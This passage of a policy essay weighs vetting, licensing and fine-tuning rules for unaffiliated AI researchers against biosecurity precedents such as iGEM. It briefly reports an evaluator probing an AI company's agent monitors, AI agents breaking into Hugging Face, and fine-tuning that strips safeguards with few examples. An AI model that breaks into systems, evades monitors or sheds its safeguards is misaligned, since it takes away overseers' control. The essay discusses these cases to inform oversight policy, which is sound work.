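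They also cite a proposal from the bioethicist Arthur Caplan and colleagues for an international clearinghouse. Sellers would have to register with it, monitor their orders and make sure that anyone buying material that could be misused had suitable credentials, containment and training. A good community lab could pass such a test, depending on what counted as a credential, because the test concerns whether the lab can handle the material safely.

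Governments have been slow to make either check compulsory. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that told recipients of federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The condition wouldn't apply to a community lab without federal grants anyway. A Senate bill from early 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen, whoever the customer is. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening for the EU in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. In July 2026, the *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still listed worldwide screening of DNA orders among its priorities.

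### Checks on people who use AI models

AI developers know more about what their customers are doing than DNA suppliers do, because they can read the prompts. They still vet customers to decide who gets more than standard access.

The least demanding kind of vetted access is the researcher access program, which usually provides free or cheaper use of a model. OpenAI's program, for example, has offered up to $1,000 in API credit to applicants with a research project. An unaffiliated researcher can reasonably apply, but the credit only pays for use of the model and doesn't permit prompts that are otherwise forbidden.

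Vetted access goes further by giving extra model access to people or organizations whose identity, purpose or competence someone has checked. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets individuals who verify their identity use its models for defensive security work with fewer obstacles. Companies can apply for whole teams, and OpenAI reserves its most permissive models for security researchers it invites. In biology, it announced a special access program in 2025 for vetted customers in fields such as biodefense.

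An identity check is much simpler than iGEM's review. From it, the company learns whom to ban if something goes wrong, but not what the person plans to do. The check suits amateurs because a pharmacist can show a passport as easily as a professor can. Once a company also asks about purpose and competence, it will be tempted to accept an employer's name as the answer.

Testers with ordinary accounts may not always get the model they think they are testing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. This is a reasonable way to protect the public without refusing every borderline question, but a tester who overlooks the switch could credit the stronger model with safe answers that the weaker one wrote. Developers should at least label such answers clearly, which would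 help every tester and require no vetting.

### Assessors inside the companies

The deepest access goes to embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within a company and can use its systems, talk to its staff and read its documents much as an employee can. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The assessors couldn't query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

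Both companies have since made longer-term arrangements. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

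All these agreements are with organizations, so an unaffiliated researcher would have to join one first. One good reason for this is that embedded assessors come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies vet assessors, supervise their work and use contracts to stop them from moving straight to a competitor. They also want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A volunteer with a job elsewhere would struggle to meet all these conditions.

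Embedded assessors also study different problems. Charnock and colleagues want them to focus on how companies use AI internally, including whether agents can escape their restrictions. An assessor doing this work is unlikely to discover what a chatbot tells a distressed customer about painkillers, so companies shouldn't use these agreements to replace access for other outsiders.

### Licensed verification organizations

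Under these agreements, the company decides whom to let in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would change this for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a federally licensed, independent verification organization. The organization would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate and have a right to see unredacted records and question staff. It would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at least every six months.

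The law professor Gillian Hadfield defended an earlier draft of the plan in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She argued that a few small groups, including METR and Apollo Research, do the best independent work, and that each depends on the access it can persuade companies to grant. In her view, compulsory verification would give them paying customers and attract more people to the work. Hadfield helped develop the idea of verification organizations, so she isn't neutral, but she is right that a group can't demand much of a company when its access depends on that company's goodwill.

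The bill allows any "person or entity" to apply for a license, so it doesn't formally exclude individuals. Applicants would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, which might be easier for an unaffiliated researcher than for an established evaluator. The other requirements are much harder. Applicants would need a plan describing their tests, how they would keep those tests up to date, how they would get a developer to correct problems, and their staff's technical qualifications. They would then have to monitor one of the world's largest AI companies continuously, which one person couldn't do, however well qualified.

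Subcontracting wouldn't help much either. A license holder could pass part of an assessment to "an organization with specialized expertise", but the bill doesn't mention individuals here, and the subcontractor would take on all the license holder's duties for that part. An unaffiliated specialist's most realistic route would be to work for a license holder. The bill would also protect license holders, but not other researchers, from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

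Smaller developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor wouldn't need a license but would need experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety, which again describes a firm. But the bill also requires a yearly government report on the market for verification organizations, including barriers to entry, which might eventually show whether small groups can compete.

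The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that Anthropic has circulated a rival draft in Congress under which evaluators would need no license. That would remove one obstacle for small groups. But licensing can also keep out evaluators who are incompetent or too close to the industry, and dropping it wouldn't give amateurs any right to enter a company.

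The table compares the conditions for each kind of access.

| Kind of access | Main condition | Could an unaffiliated person get it? |
|---|---|---|
| iGEM competition | An approved project and, for community labs, a legal entity, a laboratory and safety training | Only as part of a team |
| Reagents from suppliers with an address rule | A business address | Not at a home address, if the supplier checks |
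| OpenAI's researcher credits | A research project | Yes, if OpenAI accepts the project |
| OpenAI's security access | Proof of identity, or an invitation for the most permissive models | Yes, at the basic level |
| Embedded assessment | An agreement between the developer and an evaluation organization | Only by joining the organization |
| FRONTIER Act license | Independence, sound methods and qualified staff | In theory, but hardly in practice |
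| Evaluation under Anthropic's draft | No license | No licensing barrier, but no right of access |

### Affiliation and the choice of critics

Critics complain that vetting rewards affiliation and lets companies choose who criticizes them. The table partly supports the first complaint, since deeper access is generally harder to get without an organization.

An institution can take responsibility for a project, but its involvement is weak evidence that the project is safe. The Minnesota students had a university, a professor and a biosafety office, and their gene drive still went unnoticed until the end. iGEM's treatment of community labs suggests that it would be fairer to ask directly for what an institution normally provides, including training, a suitable place to work and a named responsible person. People without an employer can arrange most of these, at least as a group.

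The second complaint is harder to answer because an AI developer that screens testers of its own model is choosing people who may embarrass it. A DNA supplier has no particular reason to fear an iGEM team's results, and iGEM doesn't sell the products that teams examine. The AI developer's conflict of interest can affect its choices even if it is honest. A manager with 50 applications and time to read 10 will naturally start with people whose work the company already knows and likes.

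Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and tell readers when a redaction affects their conclusions. Such publication rules protect critics whom a company has let in, but not those it turned away. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would still choose and pay its verifier, but the verifier would need a government license. The Commerce Department could revoke that license or demand an extra assessment. This is a real improvement, although a developer could still look for the most lenient license holder.

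The best solution is probably for an outside body to decide who qualifies to test a model, while the developer keeps the power to stop a test at once if it becomes dangerous. A developer that stops a test should have to explain why to the outside body. The developer would lose some control over who tests its models but would no longer have to judge thousands of strangers by itself.

How much it matters when a company refuses someone special access depends on what they can do without vetting. Someone who can run nearly the same tests on an ordinary account can continue their research. Refusals will do more damage to independent research as developers put more of their models' abilities behind identity checks or send more requests to weaker models.

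### What an iGEM for AI research would screen

An AI version of iGEM would need to screen activities more carefully than materials. Almost everyone would use the same few models, so a list of approved models would do little to identify risky projects. A list of known dangerous methods would quickly go out of date. The gene drive took 11 months to get from a journal to a student team, but a new fine-tuning method can spread in days because using it doesn't require growing organisms.

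iGEM's experience with definitions is helpful here. It defined a gene drive mainly by what it does, so that a team couldn't avoid the rule by using a new technique. An AI program could similarly require permission for any training meant to make a model more willing to help with weapons, whatever the method. The definition would need clear examples and exclusions, or applicants would misread it as the six iGEM teams did. For subjects such as biological weapons, the program should also reverse iGEM's default and require permission for any activity that isn't on the list.

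The procedure could otherwise be similar. Researchers would submit a short form before they started, update it when their plans changed, and send a final version before publication. The last step would let reviewers ask about altered weights while there was still time to keep them private. iGEM's ban on releasing organisms suggests starting with a rule that altered models stay where the researcher made them unless reviewers agree to a release.

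Given the disagreement Greene and colleagues found, at least two reviewers should rate each difficult project separately before discussing it. The program could also publish short accounts of past decisions to show applicants and new reviewers what was allowed and what wasn't. Simple projects shouldn't have to wait for this process. If a proposal to test homework advice needed the same review as one about nerve agents, volunteers would run out of time and researchers would stop applying.

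The program would also have to offer benefits that justify the paperwork. iGEM offers medals, DNA and a large annual event, and its heaviest penalty within the competition is disqualification. AI developers could contribute computing time, API credit and accounts that they promise not to suspend without consulting the program first. Without such benefits, only the most cooperative researchers, who least need screening, would sign up.

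A developer shouldn't run the program alone, for the reasons already given. A nonprofit could run it with help from universities and a government AI institute, and several developers could fund it without getting a veto over projects. Bengio and colleagues call for secure access for independent third parties who evaluate AI models, and this program could extend some of that access beyond professional evaluators. iGEM shows that a small organization can screen about 400 teams a year if it has volunteers and outside partners. Far more people alter models on Hugging Face, and iGEM's example is no evidence that anyone could screen them all, so the program would have to be limited to people who want extra access.

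### The three researchers

Marta could pass an identity check in minutes, but the special access tiers for security and biology don't fit her work on drug advice. iGEM's rules for community labs would exclude her too, because she works alone. An AI program should be more flexible. Her questions involve invented patients and information that pharmacists use every day, so a one-page plan and a confirmed identity ought to be enough, and requiring a team and two advisors would be excessive. She would benefit most from an account that the developer wouldn't close without a hearing, and from knowing which model answered each prompt.

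For Owen, who already has his model, screening is mostly optional. A program could still attract him with computing time, since he is between jobs and fine-tuning a larger model would be expensive. Its reviewers would probably approve his measurements but object to releasing models that refuse nothing. If he disagreed, he could leave the program and upload them anyway. A site that hosts models could make this harder by reviewing such uploads first, much as iGEM screens the parts in its registry. He could still use another site.

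The Saturday group is in a similar position to a community lab in 2014. It has working rules and a shared server, but it is not a legal entity. To meet conditions like iGEM's, it would have to incorporate, name a director, recruit two advisors and write down how it trains new members. This would take some money and several evenings. The group would still be far too small for a FRONTIER Act license, but a developer or a screening program would then have an organization to sign an agreement with.

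## The case for restricting who may fine-tune

Owen could ignore a screening program because it only affects people who want something from it. Advocates of restriction want rules that apply to him whether or not he volunteers, or that prevent him from getting the most dangerous models.

### Why supporters want limits

Supporters of restrictions start from the point that open-weight models "cannot be recalled" once released, as CFG's researchers put it. The researchers add that fine-tuning or jailbreaking can get past the built-in safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in July 2026 that these models may be riskier than hosted ones, partly because it is so hard to monitor how people use them. Even companies that defend open weights concede in Nvidia's public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse".

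A mistaken release is permanent, so a government that waits for proof of harm can act only on the next model. Amodei worries especially about biology, where he thinks a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defense would take years. If he is right, even a small chance of such a mistake could outweigh a lot of useful research.

Supporters can also point to a gap in rules aimed only at large developers. Suppose a company tests a model, publishes its safety framework and releases the weights of a version that refuses to help with weapons. A week later, a stranger uploads a copy fine-tuned to refuse nothing. The company has met all its duties, but the rules don't cover the stranger who made the dangerous version.

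Still, neither CFG nor Amodei proposes a license for people like Owen. CFG proposes releasing models in tiers, and Amodei wants compulsory tests before release. Similarly, an August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued that developers should have to reduce their models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not they release the weights. All three proposals concern the original developer. The case for restricting fine-tuners applies the same reasoning to anyone who later alters the model, and it depends on whether a workable rule exists.

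### Fine-tuners as developers

The lightest measure gives fine-tuners a legal status and very few duties. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a federal statute drafted by Ball (2025), would treat anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, does not advocate restriction. He opens the draft by stating a preference for ordinary lawsuits over licensing, and he would have courts consider who actually controlled a system when it caused harm.

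Under this draft, Owen would be the developer of a dozen models but would have no duties. Developers must publish a safety framework if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years. The requirement to publish a document on the model's intended behavior applies mainly to services with 25 million monthly users.

But that duty also applies to anyone who develops a language model designed primarily for children, whatever the model's size. A parent who fine-tuned a small model to tell bedtime stories would have to publish a document covering the model's principles, its fixed limits and the safety tests relevant to minors before offering the model to the public. Ball may have intended this, but a rule written with companies in mind can easily apply to an amateur once the law calls that person a developer.

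### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The Commission treats this figure as indicative, which allows for exceptions.

This threshold is high. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. The threshold is a third of that, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

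Suppose Owen rents a machine and fine-tunes this model on 10 million tokens, a lot of text for one person to prepare. He uses about 6 × 70 billion × 10 million, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸, operations, which is about 1/500,000 of the threshold. A data-center chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish his run in about three hours, but would need more than 160 years to reach the threshold.

Fine-tuners who don't know and can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model use a fixed substitute. For most general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³ operations, and Owen's run is still about 8,000 times smaller than that. The Act also regulates models that people put on the market, so it doesn't apply to models that never leave his disk.

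The rule works well for covering companies that substantially rebuild someone else's model, but it does very little to protect safeguards. The 2024 experiment that compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo needed as few as ten examples. Training on ten examples of 500 tokens each, repeated ten times, would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations on the model in this calculation, or one hundred-millionth of the threshold.

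### The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Training the 70-billion-weight model took about one-sixteenth of that, so fine-tuning it raises no difficulty under the bill. The bill is much less clear about fine-tuning an open-weight model whose original training already exceeded the threshold.

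Under the bill, a model's computing total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning", so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is also a frontier model. A frontier developer is an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" using the required amount of computing. It isn't obvious whether someone who adds three hours of work to a finished model meets that definition.

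On a broad reading, a researcher who fine-tunes a frontier model has trained one, because fine-tuning is a kind of training, the result is a frontier model, and the definition doesn't require the same entity to have carried out the original run. On a narrow reading, the entity must have used more than 10²⁶ operations itself, and the reference to fine-tuning only stops a company from escaping the law by splitting its training into stages. The narrow reading is more convincing. It fits the focus on "the handful of companies" at the frontier that a sponsor, Scott Franklin, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill also uses "entity" here but "person or entity" for evaluators, which may mean that an individual can't be a frontier developer at all.

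If a court preferred the broad reading, a fine-tuner would have duties from the first day, because the lowest tier has no minimum revenue. Before releasing the model, they would have to publish a report on its languages, intended use and restrictions, which might take an evening. A public upload for general use would require this report, but private experiments would not, nor would sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it. The fine-tuner would also have to report any critical safety incident, such as loss of control of the model, within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, and each day counts separately.

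California's SB 53 has the same threshold and also counts later fine-tuning. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, at least that much computing to train the model. That wording much more clearly counts only the person's own computing, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is almost certainly not covered. Congress could copy it. To also cover companies that extensively retrain a foreign model, Congress could include anyone whose retraining uses at least a set share of the computing used to train the original, as the European Commission did.

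The table applies each rule to Owen's run. One is a U.S. export rule from January 2025, which the Commerce Department abandoned that May. It exempted models built from published weights unless the builders added a great deal of training.

| Rule | When it covers a fine-tuner | Owen's 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations on the 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's draft | Always, as a developer | Covered, with no duties |
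| EU guidelines | Above a third of the original computing | About 500,000 times too small |
| Abandoned export rule | Above 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the original, whichever is higher | About 2.4 million times too small |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ operations, perhaps including the original developer's | Not covered on either reading |
| SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations of the person's own | Not covered |

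The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but never lower it, so they couldn't use it to reach smaller projects later. Supporters of restriction might reasonably object, since better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing every year.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. As of August, one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By the middle of that month, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

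### Notification and licensing

A stricter rule would make fine-tuners notify a regulator. The FRONTIER Act has a version of this rule for large companies. They would need a current disclosure statement on file before developing or operating a frontier model, and could face a penalty of $10,000 for each day without one. Fine-tuners could file a form giving their name, the original model, the type of data and any plan to release the result.

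Owen could complete this form in ten minutes, and the regulator would then know whom to call if one of his models caused trouble. But a regulator that received a form for every altered model on Hugging Face would struggle to notice the few that mattered, and people with bad intentions wouldn't file one.

Under a licensing system, fine-tuners would need approval before they started. Germany licenses laboratories for genetic engineering, and inspectors can visit them. But an inspector couldn't tell by looking at a home graphics card whether its owner was fine-tuning a model or playing a game. A regulator could ask companies that rent out computing to check for licenses, but this would reach only large projects.

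A recent attempt to license access to hosted models went badly. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Anthropic at least had accounts it could disable, whereas nobody has a comparable list of people who have downloaded a model's weights.

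An American license would also face a constitutional challenge. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are mainly instructions for machines, unlike source code, which people use to express ideas to each other. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system. When a license affects speech, courts usually require clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Amateurs would benefit from all three. Clear criteria, for example, would give officials less freedom to reject an applicant for lacking an employer.

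If the FRONTIER Act passed, states probably could not create such a license. The act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in certain areas, which appear to include requiring approval to train or release a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. For this purpose, a developer is any entity that trains or owns a model, whatever its size, so a small group of fine-tuners could be exempt from both the federal duties and these state duties. States could still pass criminal laws about how people use AI.

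### Limits on releasing weights

The strictest measures would keep some weights from reaching the public. A government could ban open-weight models outright, or let a developer release a model only after it passed a test.

Amodei proposes testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, on cyberattacks, biology and whether they behave as their developers intend. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. For an open-weight model, a sensible test would have testers try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, then measure what the model could do. A model that passed would be tolerable even after a stranger altered it, so the government would have much less reason to license fine-tuners. The main exception would be someone who added a dangerous ability that the original lacked, for example by training it on specialized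 data about pathogens. A narrow rule about that kind of data would address this better than a general license.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, though it would not require models to pass a test before release. A suspension would also apply to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model unless the order exempted them, and to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

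This order is the closest the bill comes to a recall, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. It might cover a site that kept distributing the weights for the developer, but probably not someone who had downloaded a copy months earlier and was working alone. The order could slow the spread of a model, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people already had.

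### The dispute of July 2026

These ideas became urgent on July 16, 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even skeptical observers considered the model roughly equal to the best publicly available models from the start of the year.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. This would effectively have stopped American companies from using the labs' models without a license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of an American company's model, a practice called distillation. Uren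 (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it almost certain that some Chinese firms would go on the list and reported that Beijing was considering its own export limits.

The industry letter appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Nvidia. PPC Land later put the number at 77. The companies asked Washington not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. They argued that open weights increase competition, let customers control their own data, and allow more people to find and fix flaws. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

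OpenAI's position seemed to change within days. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) put the two companies on the same side. It also reported a warning from critics such as administration adviser David Sacks that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. By July 27, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) counted OpenAI among the letter's signatories and called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

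Amodei responded that day that his company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from doing so. He preferred to restrict chip sales to China, stop large-scale distillation and require the tests described above. But he rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favors defenders, and thought it at least as likely to favor attackers.

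Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to hosted models that compete with them. Amodei's position is more careful on safety, because he would use tests to settle a question that the letter's signatories mostly answer in advance. The events of that month didn't clearly support either side. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that the break-in at Hugging Face did not involve open weights, and an open-weight model had helped the staff investigate it.

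*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou described a narrower response, including bans on government purchases and new defenses against distillation. Hobbyists were hardly part of the argument, although a ban on the most capable downloadable models would have affected their work too.

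### Objections to restriction

Opponents argue that no computing threshold can do what supporters want. The European threshold is too high to catch changes that remove safeguards with little computing. A threshold low enough to catch them would also catch people who adapt a model to write in Welsh or sort recipes, because the amount of computing is almost no guide to what someone taught the model. Supporters could use thresholds to decide which original models need tests, since size is a better guide to ability there, and define risky fine-tuning by its purpose. That answers the objection in principle, but officials would still struggle to learn someone's purpose before that person published something.

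National rules also don't bind fine-tuners in other countries. An American licensing requirement wouldn't apply to someone abroad who altered Kimi K3 and uploaded the result for anyone to download. According to an article in Just Security, export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI when open-weight releases and communities of fine-tuners span every continent. According to another Just Security article, controls on open models would force developers to check their customers' identities, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

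Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons out of self-interest. This may be too hopeful. China is reportedly interested in limiting exports of its models, which suggests they may not always be freely available, but it could want those limits for commercial reasons rather than safety.

Partial restrictions can still be useful because they deter casual users, some of whom are dangerous. But the benefit is greatest when the model is unusually capable and few copies exist. For an older model with thousands of copies, restricting who may fine-tune it would mostly burden people who comply.

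### The three researchers

None of the fine-tuning rules would affect Marta, because she only sends prompts to a hosted model. Another order like the Commerce Department's license demand in June is a bigger threat to her, since it could remove her model overnight whatever her nationality. If the developer closed her account, she could study the same questions about drug advice on an open-weight model, but limits on releasing weights would take away that alternative.

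Supporters of restriction have people like Owen in mind, yet every threshold in the table leaves him free to continue. He could easily comply with a notification rule, but a license would be much harder for him to get if it required an employer, insurance or an approved workplace. His measurements endanger nobody while the altered models stay in his spare room, so the case for regulating him is strongest when he uploads a model that refuses nothing. Even then, the danger depends on what the original model can do. Removing its refusals adds little risk if it is too weak to help with a serious attack. If it is strong enough, the developer's decision to release it deserves more scrutiny than Owen's decision to alter it.

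The Saturday group already follows a stricter rule than any of these laws would impose, because its altered weights stay on its server. It would find notification easy, since its log already contains most of what it would have to report. The group isn't a legal entity, so under a licensing rule one member might have to apply personally and answer for what the other nine do. The group should also choose its model carefully. If it fine-tuned a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and published the result, it would be relying on the narrow reading of the FRONTIER Act, and ten volunteers with no lawyer are badly placed to test that reading in court.

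## How much harm an unaffiliated researcher can do

A license for people like Owen would be worth the burden only if they could do serious harm, and the four positions differ on that more than on anything else. Supporters of self-governance and safe harbors generally think careful outsiders can do little damage. Advocates of restriction worry that a single upload could do serious harm. Part of the disagreement comes from treating two dangers as one. A researcher could cause an accident, or could publish something that a malicious stranger then uses, and a record free of accidents is no evidence about the risk of such misuse.

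### The safety record of community labs

As far as anyone knows, community labs have a good safety record. In 2023 Mehlman and colleagues wrote that there were "no reports of dangerous lapses" in them. They found troubling cases outside the labs, where people injected themselves with homemade treatments. Josiah Zayner, who sold gene-editing kits, tried to make his own muscles grow in 2017, and another experimenter injected himself with a herpes treatment in 2018. None of these experiments appeared to have caused serious harm.

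A lack of reported accidents is weaker evidence than a count of accidents would be. Mehlman and colleagues cite no survey of the labs, and a spill that hurt nobody could easily go unrecorded. Most of the labs also keep to biosafety level 1, so the record is mainly evidence that amateurs can work safely with low-risk organisms.

Amateurs can make things that sound dangerous. A *New Yorker* writer who had done no laboratory work since high school bought a $209 kit from Zayner's company and, in a weekend, made bacteria that resist the antibiotic streptomycin. Mehlman and colleagues point out that such bacteria are already common in American meat. They also think that work with seriously infectious agents takes more sophistication than most home laboratories have, though whether that is still true is now disputed.

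### Hands-on skill

In 2014 Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris argued in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* that policymakers were overlooking tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and can't easily write down. They drew on studies of iGEM teams, which have professors to guide them. One student hoped to do laboratory work alongside computer modeling, but gave up the lab work after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics. In another study, two teams' experiments failed repeatedly, partly because standard DNA parts didn't work as described. An amateur working alone should struggle more than these supervised students did.

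Scientists at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks from new technology, disagree. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn to measure liquids and keep samples sterile in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole protocol takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

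The scientists also cite iGEM as evidence that thousands of students a year become competent quickly. Both accounts of iGEM can be right, since supervised beginners may learn fast and still fail often. But the scientists base their estimates on their own experience in laboratories, and the person they worry about has no professor to supervise them.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can teach himself difficult chemistry, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where the material has to be kept alive.

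### Trials with novices

If language models can supply the missing skill, the 2014 argument no longer holds. Researchers have tested whether they can by giving some beginners AI and others only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial on a computer. The other three trials in the table come from a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

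| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, assigned at random | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, 47 of them assigned at random | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10, five in each group | Laboratory work | Trend in favor of AI, but too few people to be sure |
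| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory work | No evidence that AI helped |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written tasks | At most a mild benefit, not statistically significant |

Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested people on tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions but no instructions and nobody to ask. Half of them could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off, so filter refusals can't explain the result.

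Only nine of the 153 people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

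These results support parts of both arguments about tacit knowledge. More than half the beginners learned to grow cells without a teacher, much as Jia and colleagues would predict. Hardly any of them completed the whole sequence in eight weeks, even with an expert-sounding assistant.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect because their tasks involved no laboratory work. Their participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and those with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better without a human. Ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without AI. All participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, but effort alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

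*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) is a later analysis of the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It covers a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before doing any bench work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 31 of the 60 people who had requested materials were using the wrong pieces or the wrong method. Of the 29 who had chosen correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded.

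Wrong choices therefore stopped more people than poor lab technique did, and the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much AI can help now. But the 41% may be too optimistic, because people who understood the DNA well enough to choose correctly may also have been better at lab work. SecureBio staff also helped run the computer trial, and much of the other evidence on this subject includes the organization's tests, so these sources are less independent of each other than they appear.

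Because these trials tested novices, they may also understate how much AI helps community lab members, with useful projects as well as dangerous ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with some university training in biology could benefit more than beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Most community lab members who answered Eireiner's survey had a science degree or were studying for one.

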